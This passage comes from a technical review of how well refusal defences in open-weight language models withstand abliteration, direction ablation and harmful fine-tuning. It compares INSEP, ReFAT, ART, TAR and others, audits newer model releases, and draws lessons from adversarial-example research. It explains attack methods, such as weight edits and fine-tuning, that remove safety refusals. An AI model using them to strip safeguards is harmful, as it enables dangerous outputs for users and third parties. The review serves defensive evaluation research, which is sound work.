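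This share is surprisingly large, given how little refusal training alone helped in the ReFAT experiments. Different models and data may explain the difference. The large share suggests that some of INSEP's lead over older defences comes from a good choice of training examples. Brugere and colleagues chose those examples partly by testing versions of INSEP on Llama-3.2-1B with their own attack suite, so the attacks were not fully held out.

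INSEP still led when prefilling was left out of the score, averaging 0.789 against 0.540 for ART, the next best defence. Its training against prefilling, which most of the rival defences lacked, therefore does not account for its lead.

Tuning the rivals narrowed the gap but did not close it. The search that raised the composite for circuit breakers on Qwen2.5-7B to 0.763 also covered INSEP and three other defences. It selected for useful behaviour and for low harm under affine editing and prefilling. In the best circuit-breaker version, harm was 0.018 under affine editing and 0.011 under the weight search, but 0.824 under standard ablation. If the composite used that worst case, it would be about 0.16. Affine editing and standard ablation both rely on the difference in means, so resistance to one attack doesn't establish resistance to another, even a closely related one.

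### Attacks missing from the comparison

INSEP lowers separability at the last token of the prompt, and the main comparison measured the refusal direction at that same token. The original attack by Arditi and colleagues tried several token positions. When the researchers allowed the same search on Llama-3.2-1B, INSEP's worst harm score rose from 0.146 in the main comparison to 0.328, while the undefended model scored 0.795. Training INSEP on five positions instead of one reduced INSEP's worst score to 0.133.

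The automated weight search is a weaker check on INSEP than on most defences because it also starts from the difference in means. The search's average harm score across the eight models was 0.081, about the same as for standard ablation. None of the attacks repeatedly re-estimated the direction with earlier ablations in place. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, that method defeated ReFAT, circuit breakers, RepBend and DDO. It is directly relevant to INSEP because the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, which training brings together in the intact model, may differ again if later layers rebuild a refusal signal after ablation.

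An attacker can also find a direction without using averages, as in the cone search by Wollschläger and colleagues. Winninger (2026) repeats this search in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* and describes its two aims: removing the directions should make the model answer harmful requests, and adding them should make it refuse harmless ones. Neither aim requires harmful and harmless prompts to have different averages. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who optimises directions on the defended model.

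Optimal-transport ablation tests more directly whether refusal now depends on variance. Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026), in *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*, transform harmful activations so that both their average and their covariance (how much they vary, and which numbers vary together) match those of harmless ones. For a single number x, with standard deviations s_H on harmful prompts and s_S on harmless ones, the transformation is

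T(x) = m_S + (s_S / s_H)(x − m_H)

Here m_H and m_S are the averages of x. In the toy model with values of 3 and −1, both averages are 1, s_H is 2 and s_S is 0.1. The transformation moves 3 to 1.1 and −1 to 0.9, the values found on harmless prompts. The later layer that triggered refusal based on distance from 1 therefore no longer does so, although ordinary ablation could not have prevented it from triggering refusal.

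The stronger version of this attack beat standard ablation on each of six undefended models, by about 4 to 37 percentage points. It sometimes made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. It also changes activations while the model runs, so the result is harder to share than edited weights. Nanfack and colleagues did not test it on models with recent defences, and Brugere and colleagues left it out of their comparison, so nobody has reported how well INSEP resists it.

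Either outcome is plausible. INSEP increased the spread of activations along the refusal direction, and this attack removes differences in spread between the two kinds of prompt. However, the researchers reported one spread for both kinds combined, so the two kinds may not differ in spread. The overall length of the activations hardly distinguished them, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.54. Matching averages and covariance might also leave refusal intact if it depends on a more complicated pattern.

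The main comparison also excludes harmful fine-tuning, though Brugere and colleagues report one short test on Llama-3.2-1B. INSEP's harm score after fine-tuning was 0.717, and the undefended model's was 0.727. They left this attack out of the ranking because it did not separate the defences, all of which ended up close to the undefended model. That makes sense for a ranking of defences against ablation, but anyone using the ranking to judge safety depth would need to know that INSEP's advantage almost disappeared under fine-tuning.

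## Resistance to ablation and resistance to fine-tuning compared

Defended models show that resistance to ablation and resistance to fine-tuning are different properties. The difference is easy to miss in undefended models, because both attacks usually succeed against them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples raised attack success to between 72 and 79%, and Brugere and colleagues found standard ablation highly effective against the same base model.

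### What each attack can change

Ablation acts only along directions and in layers that the evaluator has chosen beforehand. Fine-tuning starts from the answers the attacker wants. Let L be the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts a set of harmful example answers. Each training step changes every trainable weight w to

w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L changes as w changes. Any weight that affects the answer moves, wherever it sits in the network.

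In the earlier weapons, fraud and hacking model, harmful prompts reach 6 before ablation and 4 after it, both above the refusal threshold of 3. Fine-tuning can raise the threshold from 3 to 7, which leaves the activations and refusal directions unchanged but makes the model answer every harmful request.

Fine-tuning real models changes the activations too. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that, across five models, harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of a reply opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The fine-tuning also rotated the directions associated with harmfulness by 54.4° on average, giving a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original directions.

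In principle, a model that no fine-tuning could break would also withstand abliteration. Abliteration replaces a weight matrix W with W − r(r′W), where r is the refusal direction and r′ is the same direction written as a row. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, adds the product of two thin matrices to W, and −r times r′W is such a product, so fine-tuning can reach the abliterated weights. Fine-tuning may still break a model that withstands abliteration, because it can also make changes that are not ablations along any direction, such as raising a threshold from 3 to 7.

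Real tests cover only a handful of training runs, though, and these may not include one that produces the abliterated weights. A defence can therefore block every run its developers tried and still leave the model vulnerable to ablation. Attackers also have reason to try ablation first. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that it takes less computation than fine-tuning and lowers the quality of answers to harmless open-ended questions by less.

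### Ablating models trained to resist fine-tuning

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested this gap on two safeguards, TAR and SEAM.

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), by Rishub Tamirisa and others, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. In each round, the program fine-tunes a copy of the current model on harmful data for several steps and measures how much more likely the copy is to give harmful answers than to refuse. It then adjusts the original weights so that the model would be more likely to refuse after the same attack. Another loss term keeps the model's answers and activations on harmless text close to the original.

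SEAM, by Yuhui Wang and others, makes harmful training damage the model by pushing the gradients of the loss on harmful and harmless answers toward opposite directions. Suppose a model has two weights, and these gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), with a cosine similarity of −0.8. A harmful training step changes the weights by (−0.1, 0), which lowers the harmful loss by 0.1 and raises the harmless loss by 0.08. As the attack continues, the model gets worse at everything else. But a change of (−0.1, −0.14) would lower the harmful loss just as much and leave the harmless loss almost unchanged. The damage comes from following the gradient of the harmful loss, which abliteration doesn't do.

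Kuo and colleagues applied both safeguards to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They edited one layer at a time at three strengths, which gave 96 edited versions of each model, and counted a request as answered if any of the 96 answered it. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Benchmark | Model | Attack success before ablation (%) | Attack success after ablation (%) | Ablation resistance (%) |
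|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5 | 97 | 3 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 96 | 4 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 62 or 68 | 40 or 33 |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7 | 97 | 3 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 93 | 7 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 33 or 77 | 94 or 32 |
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13 | 85 | 17 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 73 | 28 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 26 | 78 |

SEAM gave almost no protection on AdvBench and HarmBench. TAR did better, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper reports two different sets of attack success rates for what is supposedly the same full search over 96 edits. The lower rates are in the main results, and the higher ones are in an analysis of how many edits an attacker needs to try. For HarmBench, the higher rate is more believable than the 33% in the main results. Five randomly chosen edits already succeeded on 52% of requests, so the best of all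 96 could hardly do worse.

Counting the best of 96 edits also overstates the attacker's success, since an attacker would usually publish one edited model. When the researchers used separate prompts to choose a single edit, attack success on BeaverTails was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR, compared with 5% for TAR before ablation. On AdvBench it was 84% for SEAM and 30% for TAR. Ten chosen edits achieved, on average, 85% of the success rate of all 96.

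TAR's training did not include ablation, so its resistance to a single edit suggests that training against fine-tuning also gives some protection against ablation. Damage to the model could account for part of this resistance. TAR lowered the MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, and before any attack the TAR model answered four times as many HarmBench requests as the undefended one. The benefit also varied by model. On Gemma-3-1B, the full search succeeded on 76% of BeaverTails requests against TAR, compared with 93% with no defence.

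### Adding ablation to the training

The same researchers propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), one of the methods compared with INSEP. During training, ART computes a refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the weights to make those answers less likely in the ablated model, while a second loss term trains the intact model on the desired responses.

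Unlike ReFAT, ART only discourages harmful answers and doesn't specify what the ablated model should produce instead. This may be why Brugere and colleagues got so many evasive replies from their ART model.

On Gemma-3-1B, ART lowered attack success under ablation from 93% to 49% with no other safeguard, from 80% to 64% on top of SEAM, and from 76% to 55% on top of TAR. The abstract reports reductions of 10 to 20 points for ablation, prefilling and the two combined, but the individual results range from 3 to 44 points. When the attacker combined ablation with prefilling, 56% to 68% of harmful requests still succeeded against the three ART models. ART alone also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

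Kuo and colleagues then subjected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to both ablation and fine-tuning. These are attack success rates on BeaverTails:

| Model | Ablation (%) | Harmful fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.0 | 76.6 |
| TAR | 83.0 | 50.4 |
| ART | 65.0 | 76.8 |
| TAR and ART together | 67.0 | 43.0 |

ART cut attack success under ablation by 34 points but did not reduce it under fine-tuning. A developer who measured only ablation resistance would see real progress and miss that the model was still as easy to attack by fine-tuning as before. Combining ART with TAR kept most of the benefit of each, but two thirds of harmful requests still succeeded under ablation.

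TAR's 83.0% under ablation is hard to reconcile with its 26% on the same benchmark in the earlier experiment. The later experiment used a different judge and held-out prompts, but the undefended model's figure rose only from 85% to 99%. TAR's apparent protection against ablation may therefore depend heavily on how evaluators measure it.

### Fine-tuning models trained to resist ablation

Most papers on ablation defences report no test of resistance to fine-tuning, including those on DeepRefusal, extended refusal, DDO and refusal aliases. *Bait-and-Recover* does not claim that its defence protects against fine-tuning. INSEP's developers ran one short fine-tuning test, in which it did little better than no defence.

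Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 models with eight kinds of fine-tuning and one attack on the embeddings, and measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is. For each model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. This limit excludes attacks that make a model compliant by badly damaging its general abilities.

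Their models included published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ReFAT, LAT and circuit breakers. Each of the 21 models exceeded a harm score of 0.74 under its worst attack, and undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88. Of the five defended versions, only TAR and CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, showed any improvement, and it was partial in both cases. ReFAT is the most informative case because Muhamed and colleagues measured an ablation resistance of 96% for a published ReFAT version of this model, probably with the same weights. ReFAT made refusals withstand standard ablation but gave little or no protection against fine-tuning.

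ReFAT also failed the automated weight search, so it may never have properly resisted ablation. That objection doesn't apply to the model in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The researchers started from an abliterated Llama 3 8B and used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect harmful answers as the model produced them. They trained the model until the probes no longer detected harm, and kept updating the probes so that the model couldn't evade them merely by shifting its activations.

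They then attacked the most successful version with an automated weight search of 200 trials. That version's StrongREJECT score rose only from 0.13 to 0.17, while that of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 0.09 to 0.76. The result reversed when they fine-tuned both models on harmless conversations alone. The probe-trained model, which had been much harder to ablate, lost its safety as its score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard model's score went only from 0.11 to 0.12. The starting scores differ between the two tests because the researchers used a newer judge for the second.

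The researchers suggest that further training overrides the small update they had added to an abliterated model, but they didn't test this. If they are right, safety that a developer builds into a model from the start might last longer. The model's ablation resistance may also be high because it rarely refuses, so removing a refusal direction has little effect. It explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts. More often it produced disrupted text or reinterpreted the request, for example by answering a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb" dish.

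The two models also differed much less when the fine-tuning data included harmful examples. When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, all versions scored between 0.66 and 0.87, and the probe-trained model scored up to 0.20 lower than the standard one. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the fine-tuning data.

*Fool's Gold* found a similar limit for its false answers, which fine-tuning on hazardous data greatly reduced.

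### How the choice of fine-tuning test changes the result

A good fine-tuning result can mislead as easily as a good ablation result. Xiangyu Qi and others made this argument in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Kuo and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that TAR fails under simple variations of the fine-tuning attacks it is meant to resist. Hossain and colleagues cite it as a case where unreliable tests led to conclusions that others overturned. They also cite a review by Stephen Casper and others, which shows that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers put the best defences at several hundred.

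Hossain and colleagues show that a defence tuned to resist a weak fine-tuning attack can still fail against a stronger one. They created a weak attack with few training steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned two defences to resist it. On Qwen3-8B, the tuned version of Booster reduced the harm score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences on all three models they tested. An evaluator who ran only the weak attack would have called the tuned Booster a success. The pattern is the same as with ReFAT, with fine-tuning in place of ablation.

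The same caution applies to TAR. In the test by Kuo and colleagues, where only a tenth of the examples were harmful, TAR reduced attack success by about a third. When Hossain and colleagues trained their own TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average harm across the malicious attacks fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. The published TAR version had a lower worst-case score than the undefended model, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 without the defence. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from not following the answer format.

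ReFAT, ART and the probe-trained model show fairly clearly that a model can resist ablation and still lose its refusals under fine-tuning. The evidence that a model can resist fine-tuning but not ablation is weaker. TAR and SEAM show that training against fine-tuning doesn't reliably protect against ablation, but neither has convincingly resisted fine-tuning in independent tests. Nobody has yet ablated a model whose refusals were known to survive strong fine-tuning, so such a model might resist ablation too.

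### When the model lacks the knowledge

All of these defences leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to stop it from coming out. Kuo and colleagues blame this for the failures they found, and suggest that robust safety will require removing the knowledge. Kyle O'Brien and others take that approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering the pretraining data so that the model doesn't learn the dangerous material.

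Ablation resistance is a poor measure of risk for a model trained on filtered data. Suppose such a model refuses every question about a dangerous procedure and answers all of them after ablation, but gets the essential steps wrong because it never learned them. Its ablation resistance is 0%, but an attacker gains almost nothing. Another model might score 95% even though a few hours of fine-tuning would make it give complete and accurate instructions.

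Judges often miss this difference because they score whether an answer is compliant and convincing, not whether it is correct. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost ability, fine-tuning produced versions of Qwen3-8B that the judge rated as harmful even though their MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. In *Fool's Gold*, a compliance classifier counted nearly 100% of the attacked models' answers as successful attacks, although many of them contained a fatal error.

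Developers can change pretraining data to make a model safer without removing knowledge. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) ablated small models whose developers had added safety during pretraining, partly by rephrasing data and attaching tags to it. One version trained on rephrased data refused the largest number of harmful prompts before ablation but lost many of those refusals afterwards. Adding the tags kept refusals high. The study counted refusals on 50 harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether the versions that complied knew anything dangerous.

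Filtering can't protect models that developers have already trained, as *Fool's Gold* points out, and an attacker may be able to supply what a filtered model lacks. *Fool's Gold* reports that when defended and undefended models were fine-tuned on the same hazardous data, the data largely determined how much correct detail they recovered. An evaluator of a filtered model therefore needs to know how much dangerous material an attacker would have to provide before the model's answers became correct. Ablation can't measure this because it can only remove something from a model, while fine-tuning can also teach it something new.

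## Whether newer model releases resist ablation better

Researchers built most of the defences discussed so far to withstand a particular attack. Companies aren't known to train their ordinary releases against ablation, so if newer models resist it better than older ones, that would be stronger evidence of safety depth than ReFAT's 96%.

The developer of a popular abliteration tool claims that ordinary abliteration works easily on older models but is often "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones, and that a method he wrote, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), still works on them. Richard Young tested the claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, dated November 2026.

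### Five pairs of releases

Young compared an older and a newer model from each of four families (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small), all with 22 to 32 billion parameters. He also compared a pair of smaller Qwen models. The newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

He attacked every model with three direction-based methods. The first removes the difference-in-means direction. The second, projected ablation, subtracts from that direction the part it shares with the average harmless activation, ablates what remains, and then restores the edited weights to their original size. The third removes four directions found with a self-organising map. He also used a fourth method on the small pair, which estimates the direction in a different space. ARA edits each targeted weight matrix without estimating a direction, fitting the edit so that the matrix's outputs on harmful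 prompts resemble its outputs on harmless ones.

Each method had the same budget on each model. A program tried 100 edits and set aside those that changed the probabilities of the first token on harmless prompts by more than a fixed limit. From the rest it kept the edit that left the fewest refusals on 100 development prompts. Young then gave the edited model 972 other harmful prompts, and an automatic judge called WildGuard decided which responses were refusals. (Of these prompts, 44 closely match prompts in the search data, but leaving them out changed no comparison by more than 1.9 points.)

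The last three columns of the table give the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points.

| Pair | Refusals before ablation, older and newer (%) | Difference before ablation | Difference after direction-based methods (average) | Difference after ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8, 89.9 | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3, 89.3 | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
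| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2, 84.1 | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7, 73.6 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1, 88.5 | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The tool developer's account fits the OLMo results best. Projected ablation left a refusal rate of 3.6% in the older OLMo model and 65.0% in the newer one, while ARA left 13.3% and 10.8%. The account fits Gemma less well and hardly fits Qwen, where ARA left far more refusals in the newer model. None of the four larger pairs had a newer model that kept more refusals under every method.

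### A higher starting rate is not resistance

Three of the newer models refused considerably more harmful requests than their predecessors before anyone edited them. This can look like resistance to ablation. Projected ablation on the small Qwen pair gives a simple example:

| Model | Refusals before ablation (%) | Refusals after ablation (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 13.8 | 19 |
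| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 | 18.0 | 20 |

After ablation the newer model refuses 4.2 points more, and with 972 prompts the difference is statistically significant. An evaluator who looked only at the edited models would conclude that the newer one was harder to ablate. But both models lost about four fifths of their refusals. If the newer model had kept exactly the same share as the older one, it would still have refused 16.9% of requests, so its higher starting rate accounts for about 3 of the 4.2 points. (These shares count only refusals, so they aren't directly comparable with scores based on attack success.)

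Subtracting the starting difference, which Young also reports, overcorrects if ablation removes a similar share of refusals from each model. A gap of 16 points before the attack should then shrink to about 3, but the subtraction gives about 4 − 16 = −12 points, as if the newer model were much easier to ablate. Young therefore also measures the share of prompts refused by each original model that were still refused after the edit. Under direction-based removal, this share rose by 43.4 points from the older OLMo model to the newer one and by 13.5 points in the small Qwen pair. In the other three pairs, it changed by between −6.6 and +6.0 points.

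The two corrections give opposite results for the larger Qwen pair under direction-based removal. Subtracting the starting difference turns the newer model's 10.7-point lead in refusal rate into a deficit of 2.4 points. But the newer model also kept a larger share of its refusals, by about 6 points, so its higher starting rate explains only about half of the lead. In the Mistral Small pair, the newer model started 17.9 points higher and ended 1.2 points lower, so comparing only the edited models would miss that ablation removed more refusals from the newer one.

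### Prompts, judge, budget and seed

Of the 972 prompts, 772 come from four public benchmarks and 200 from a collection of requests for malicious code that Young compiled. Under the direction-based methods, the newer Gemma model kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one on the code requests and 6.8 points less on the public prompts. The average of +4.7 points is simply

(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ 4.7

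Without the code requests, the benchmark would have shown Gemma becoming slightly easier to ablate. The OLMo increase was 45.2 points on the public prompts but only 4.8 on the code requests, where many edited models had hardly any refusals left to compare.

The measured refusal rate also depends on the judge. The search tool counts a response as a refusal if its first 100 tokens contain any phrase from a list. Averaged over 42 edited models, this count agreed with WildGuard to within half a point, but for individual models the two differed by 7 points on average, in both directions. When the keyword count covered the whole response, it found 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard, mainly because models often add a warning late in an answer that WildGuard classifies as compliant. On the newer Gemma model after ARA, the keyword method counted 22.3% of responses as refusals, while WildGuard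 counted 0.6%.

WildGuard is also not independent of the OLMo models. The same developer made both, and the models' published training data include about 50,000 prompts from the dataset used to train WildGuard. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, the OLMo increase under direction-based removal was 32.3 points instead of 36.9, so the finding doesn't depend on this connection.

Counting harmful answers instead of refusals also changed some conclusions. A separate classifier rated about three quarters of the non-refusals from the larger edited models as harmful. By its ratings, the newer Gemma model gave fewer harmful answers than its predecessor after all three direction-based methods, but resistance measured by refusals clearly increased for only one of them.

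Loosening the limit on side effects can nearly eliminate a large difference between newer and older models. At half the study's limit, the newer of the larger Qwen models refused 98 of the 100 development prompts after ARA, and the older one refused 12. At the study's limit the figures were 63 and 10, and at twice the limit they were 21 and 8. These are keyword counts on prompts used in the search, so they are a rough guide at best. At the study's limit, such counts gave the opposite result from WildGuard for ARA in three of the four larger pairs.

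The search results also depend on the random seed. When Young repeated the ten searches on the small Qwen pair with a different seed, the refusal rate after ablation changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The gap between the two models after ARA fell from 14.2 points to zero. In the worked example, the gap after projected ablation went from 4.2 points to 30.1.

Young estimated from these repeats that one search result has a standard deviation, σ, of 9.2 points. Comparing two models involves two searches, so the standard deviation of a comparison is σ√2, or about 13 points. Only five of the 16 comparisons in the larger pairs exceeded twice that, and the ARA result for Gemma exceeded it by a tenth of a point.

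This calculation assumes that chance matters equally at every refusal rate. Chance may matter less near 0% and 100%, where the rate has little room to move. Young therefore tried a version in which the standard deviation is 0.83 × p(1 − p), where p is the share of requests refused. This standard deviation is 21 points at 50% refusal and half a point at 0.6%. Only one comparison, projected ablation on OLMo, then exceeded twice its expected variation. The ten repeats fit both versions about equally well. They also come from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and chance may affect searches on larger models differently.

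### What a higher score could mean

The OLMo result is the hardest to dismiss as chance, and the newer model may really spread refusal more widely. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that the refusal direction of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model largely reflects the first words of the refusals it was trained on. When these openings are repetitive, training concentrates its changes in a few directions. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the changes, which measures how evenly they are spread across directions, and made refusals harder to ablate. For example, three directions with strengths of 10, 1 and 1 have a stable rank of (100 + 1 + 1) / 100 = 1.02, while three directions that all have a strength of 10 have a stable rank of 3.

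ARA's success on the newer OLMo model is consistent with this explanation, because ARA can change many directions at once. But ARA has a different objective and searches over different edits, so its success doesn't show how many directions refusal occupies. Young did not measure stable rank, and nobody has shown that the newer OLMo model was trained on more varied refusals.

Newer models may also resist ablation better because of their architecture rather than their safety training. In the Gemma and OLMo models, a normalisation step separately rescales each number in a module's output before adding it to the residual stream. Suppose the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an edited module outputs (4, −3, 1). Its component along r is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, as the edit intended. If normalisation then doubles the first number, the output becomes (8, −3, 1), whose component along r is 4.8 − 2.4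 = 2.4. This restores part of the refusal signal, so the model would keep more of its refusals.

Young tested this with a version of projected ablation that corrects for the rescaling. Refusals fell by a further 4.2 points on the older Gemma model and 19.9 on the newer one, although the newer one also lost 21.4 points of average ability. On the older and newer OLMo models, refusals fell by a further 3.1 and 7.5 points. This narrowed the gap between the OLMo models only from 61.4 points to 57.0, so the rescaling explains little of it. Young did not correct the other two direction-based methods.

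Later layers might also compensate more strongly in some newer models, which the study did not measure, or the evaluator might have estimated the direction badly. The newer Gemma model illustrates the risk of a bad estimate. After removal of the difference in means, it refused 90.1% of requests, up from 89.3%, so it kept 101% of its original refusal rate. After ARA, it refused 0.6% and kept less than 1% of that rate. The cause of the failed difference-in-means edit is unknown, but excluding it would make the average change for Gemma under direction-based removal −1.1 points instead of +4.7.

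Differences in safety training may also explain why some models resist ablation better. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) examined abliteration in 24 open models and found that the training method predicted the loss of refusals better than architecture or family did. Models trained with direct preference optimisation typically lost about 30 points, while those trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lost 5 to 8. But all the Qwen3 models are in the GRPO group, so it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the developer.

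That study also rated Mistral Small as fully resistant, with its refusal rate falling by less than one point. In Young's tests, three of the four methods cut refusals to between 3.7% and 7.2% on both Mistral Small versions. The two studies used different prompts and edits, and perhaps different versions of the model. A drop in points is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, since the rate can't fall far if the model refused few of the test prompts before the edit.

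### What one audit can support

The ARA comparisons are the weakest part of Young's study because the analysis included only one ARA run for each of the larger models. The program also had to refit each ARA edit after the search, and four edits changed noticeably when it refitted them on a different type of processor. Young's ARA version of the newer large Qwen model refused 40.4% of the test prompts, while a public ARA version refused 26.4%. The apparent failure of ARA on newer Qwen models therefore depends on an edit that was less effective than one someone else had already made.

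No human checked WildGuard's labels, and nobody has validated WildGuard on edited models. Young also collected one response per prompt, with reasoning switched off, and added several analyses after seeing the results. The newer models differ from the older ones in size, architecture and training data as well as age, so even a reliable difference in resistance wouldn't show that better safety training caused it.

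If the developer of Olmo-3.1-32B had commissioned only the direction-based part of this audit, it could have accurately reported that the model refused 84% of the harmful prompts before ablation and 42 to 68% afterwards, depending on the method. These figures come from one automatic judge and one search per method. With the same tests on OLMo-2-32B, the developer could have added that the older model still refused only 4 to 34% after ablation, and that the difference was probably larger than chance would produce.

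The developer could not claim that the model resists abliteration, since refusals fell to 10.8% under ARA and to 0.7% in a publicly available edited version, whose average score on ability tests was within a point of the original's. The developer also could not claim that newer models in general are harder to ablate, because the same audit of Mistral Small would have suggested otherwise.

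## How research on adversarial examples learned to test defences

On the newer Gemma model in Young's audit, removing the difference-in-means direction slightly increased refusals, while ARA removed nearly all of them. Years earlier, researchers studying image classifiers had also seen standard attacks fail on defended models that different attacks then broke. Between 2018 and 2020 they worked out much of what is now known about how to tell real robustness from a failed attack.

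### Adversarial examples and the attacker's gradient

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it looks unchanged to a person, but the classifier gives it the wrong label. Researchers commonly limit the change to at most 0.031 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Attackers usually find the alteration with the gradient, which tells them how fast the classifier's error L rises as each pixel gets brighter. One step changes the image x to

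x + α · sign(∂L/∂x)

so every pixel moves by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the error. If three pixels have slopes of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2 and α is 0.01, the attacker brightens the first and third, darkens the second, and raises the error by about 0.01 × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.007. An iterative attack repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, computing a new gradient at each step and pulling back any pixel that has moved too far.

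A developer can stop this attack by making the classifier less sensitive to small changes, or by making the gradient useless to the attacker. Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Changing a pixel from 0.62 to 0.621 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attacker has no direction to follow. But changing it from 0.64 to 0.66 moves the rounded value from 0.6 to 0.7, which may still change the label. The adversarial examples still exist, but the usual way of finding them no longer works.

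### Defences that spoiled the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this effect and described three causes: operations with no useful gradient, such as rounding; randomness in the model or its input; and very long computations that make the gradient vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each was said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly by estimating the gradient better.

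One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported that the classifier still labelled 80% of attacked images correctly. Athalye and colleagues reduced this accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. They attribute the result to the weak attack used in training, which didn't prepare the model for a stronger one. Similarly, ReFAT trained a model against a single round of ablation, and a weight search then removed the model's refusals.

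In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, adversarial images built for a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which used the defended model's own gradient, left it at 80%. This was already a clue that the direct attack wasn't working properly, because an attacker with more information shouldn't do worse.

Both defences that held up used adversarial training. The better one labelled 47% of attacked images correctly, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its developers' claims. So the precedent doesn't imply that every defence against ablation will fail. Of the defences against ablation, decoy signals are most like obfuscated gradients, because they spoil the attacker's estimate without changing the refusal mechanism.

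### Why the developers' own adaptive tests fell short

The remedy was the adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences whose developers tested them this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined, although the developers of almost all of them had already run adaptive attacks.

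Developers had often tested a new defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. One defence blanked out random pixels and then reconstructed the image. Its developers attacked it using gradients that were each computed from a single random draw, and the classifier kept 35% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 15% when Tramèr and colleagues averaged each gradient over many draws.

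Other tests used attacks with the wrong objective. One defence gave each label its own detector and rejected an image unless the detector for the predicted label accepted it. The developers' attack tried to satisfy the detectors for all the wrong labels at once, although an attacker needs to satisfy only one. Aiming at one label at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to survive, because its developers seemed to have done everything right. The developers of another defence left a standard step out of their attack code.

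Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. By this standard, the automated weight search is a strong attack but not an adaptive one, since evaluators ran essentially the same search on every defence. *Fool's Gold* cites a similar criticism of fine-tuning tests, that they can mislead unless evaluators design a new attack for the defended model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent language-model defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

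Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time. In their view, a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. By the same reasoning, the few minutes that DDO adds to an attack don't make a model's safety any deeper.

### The warning signs as ablation tests

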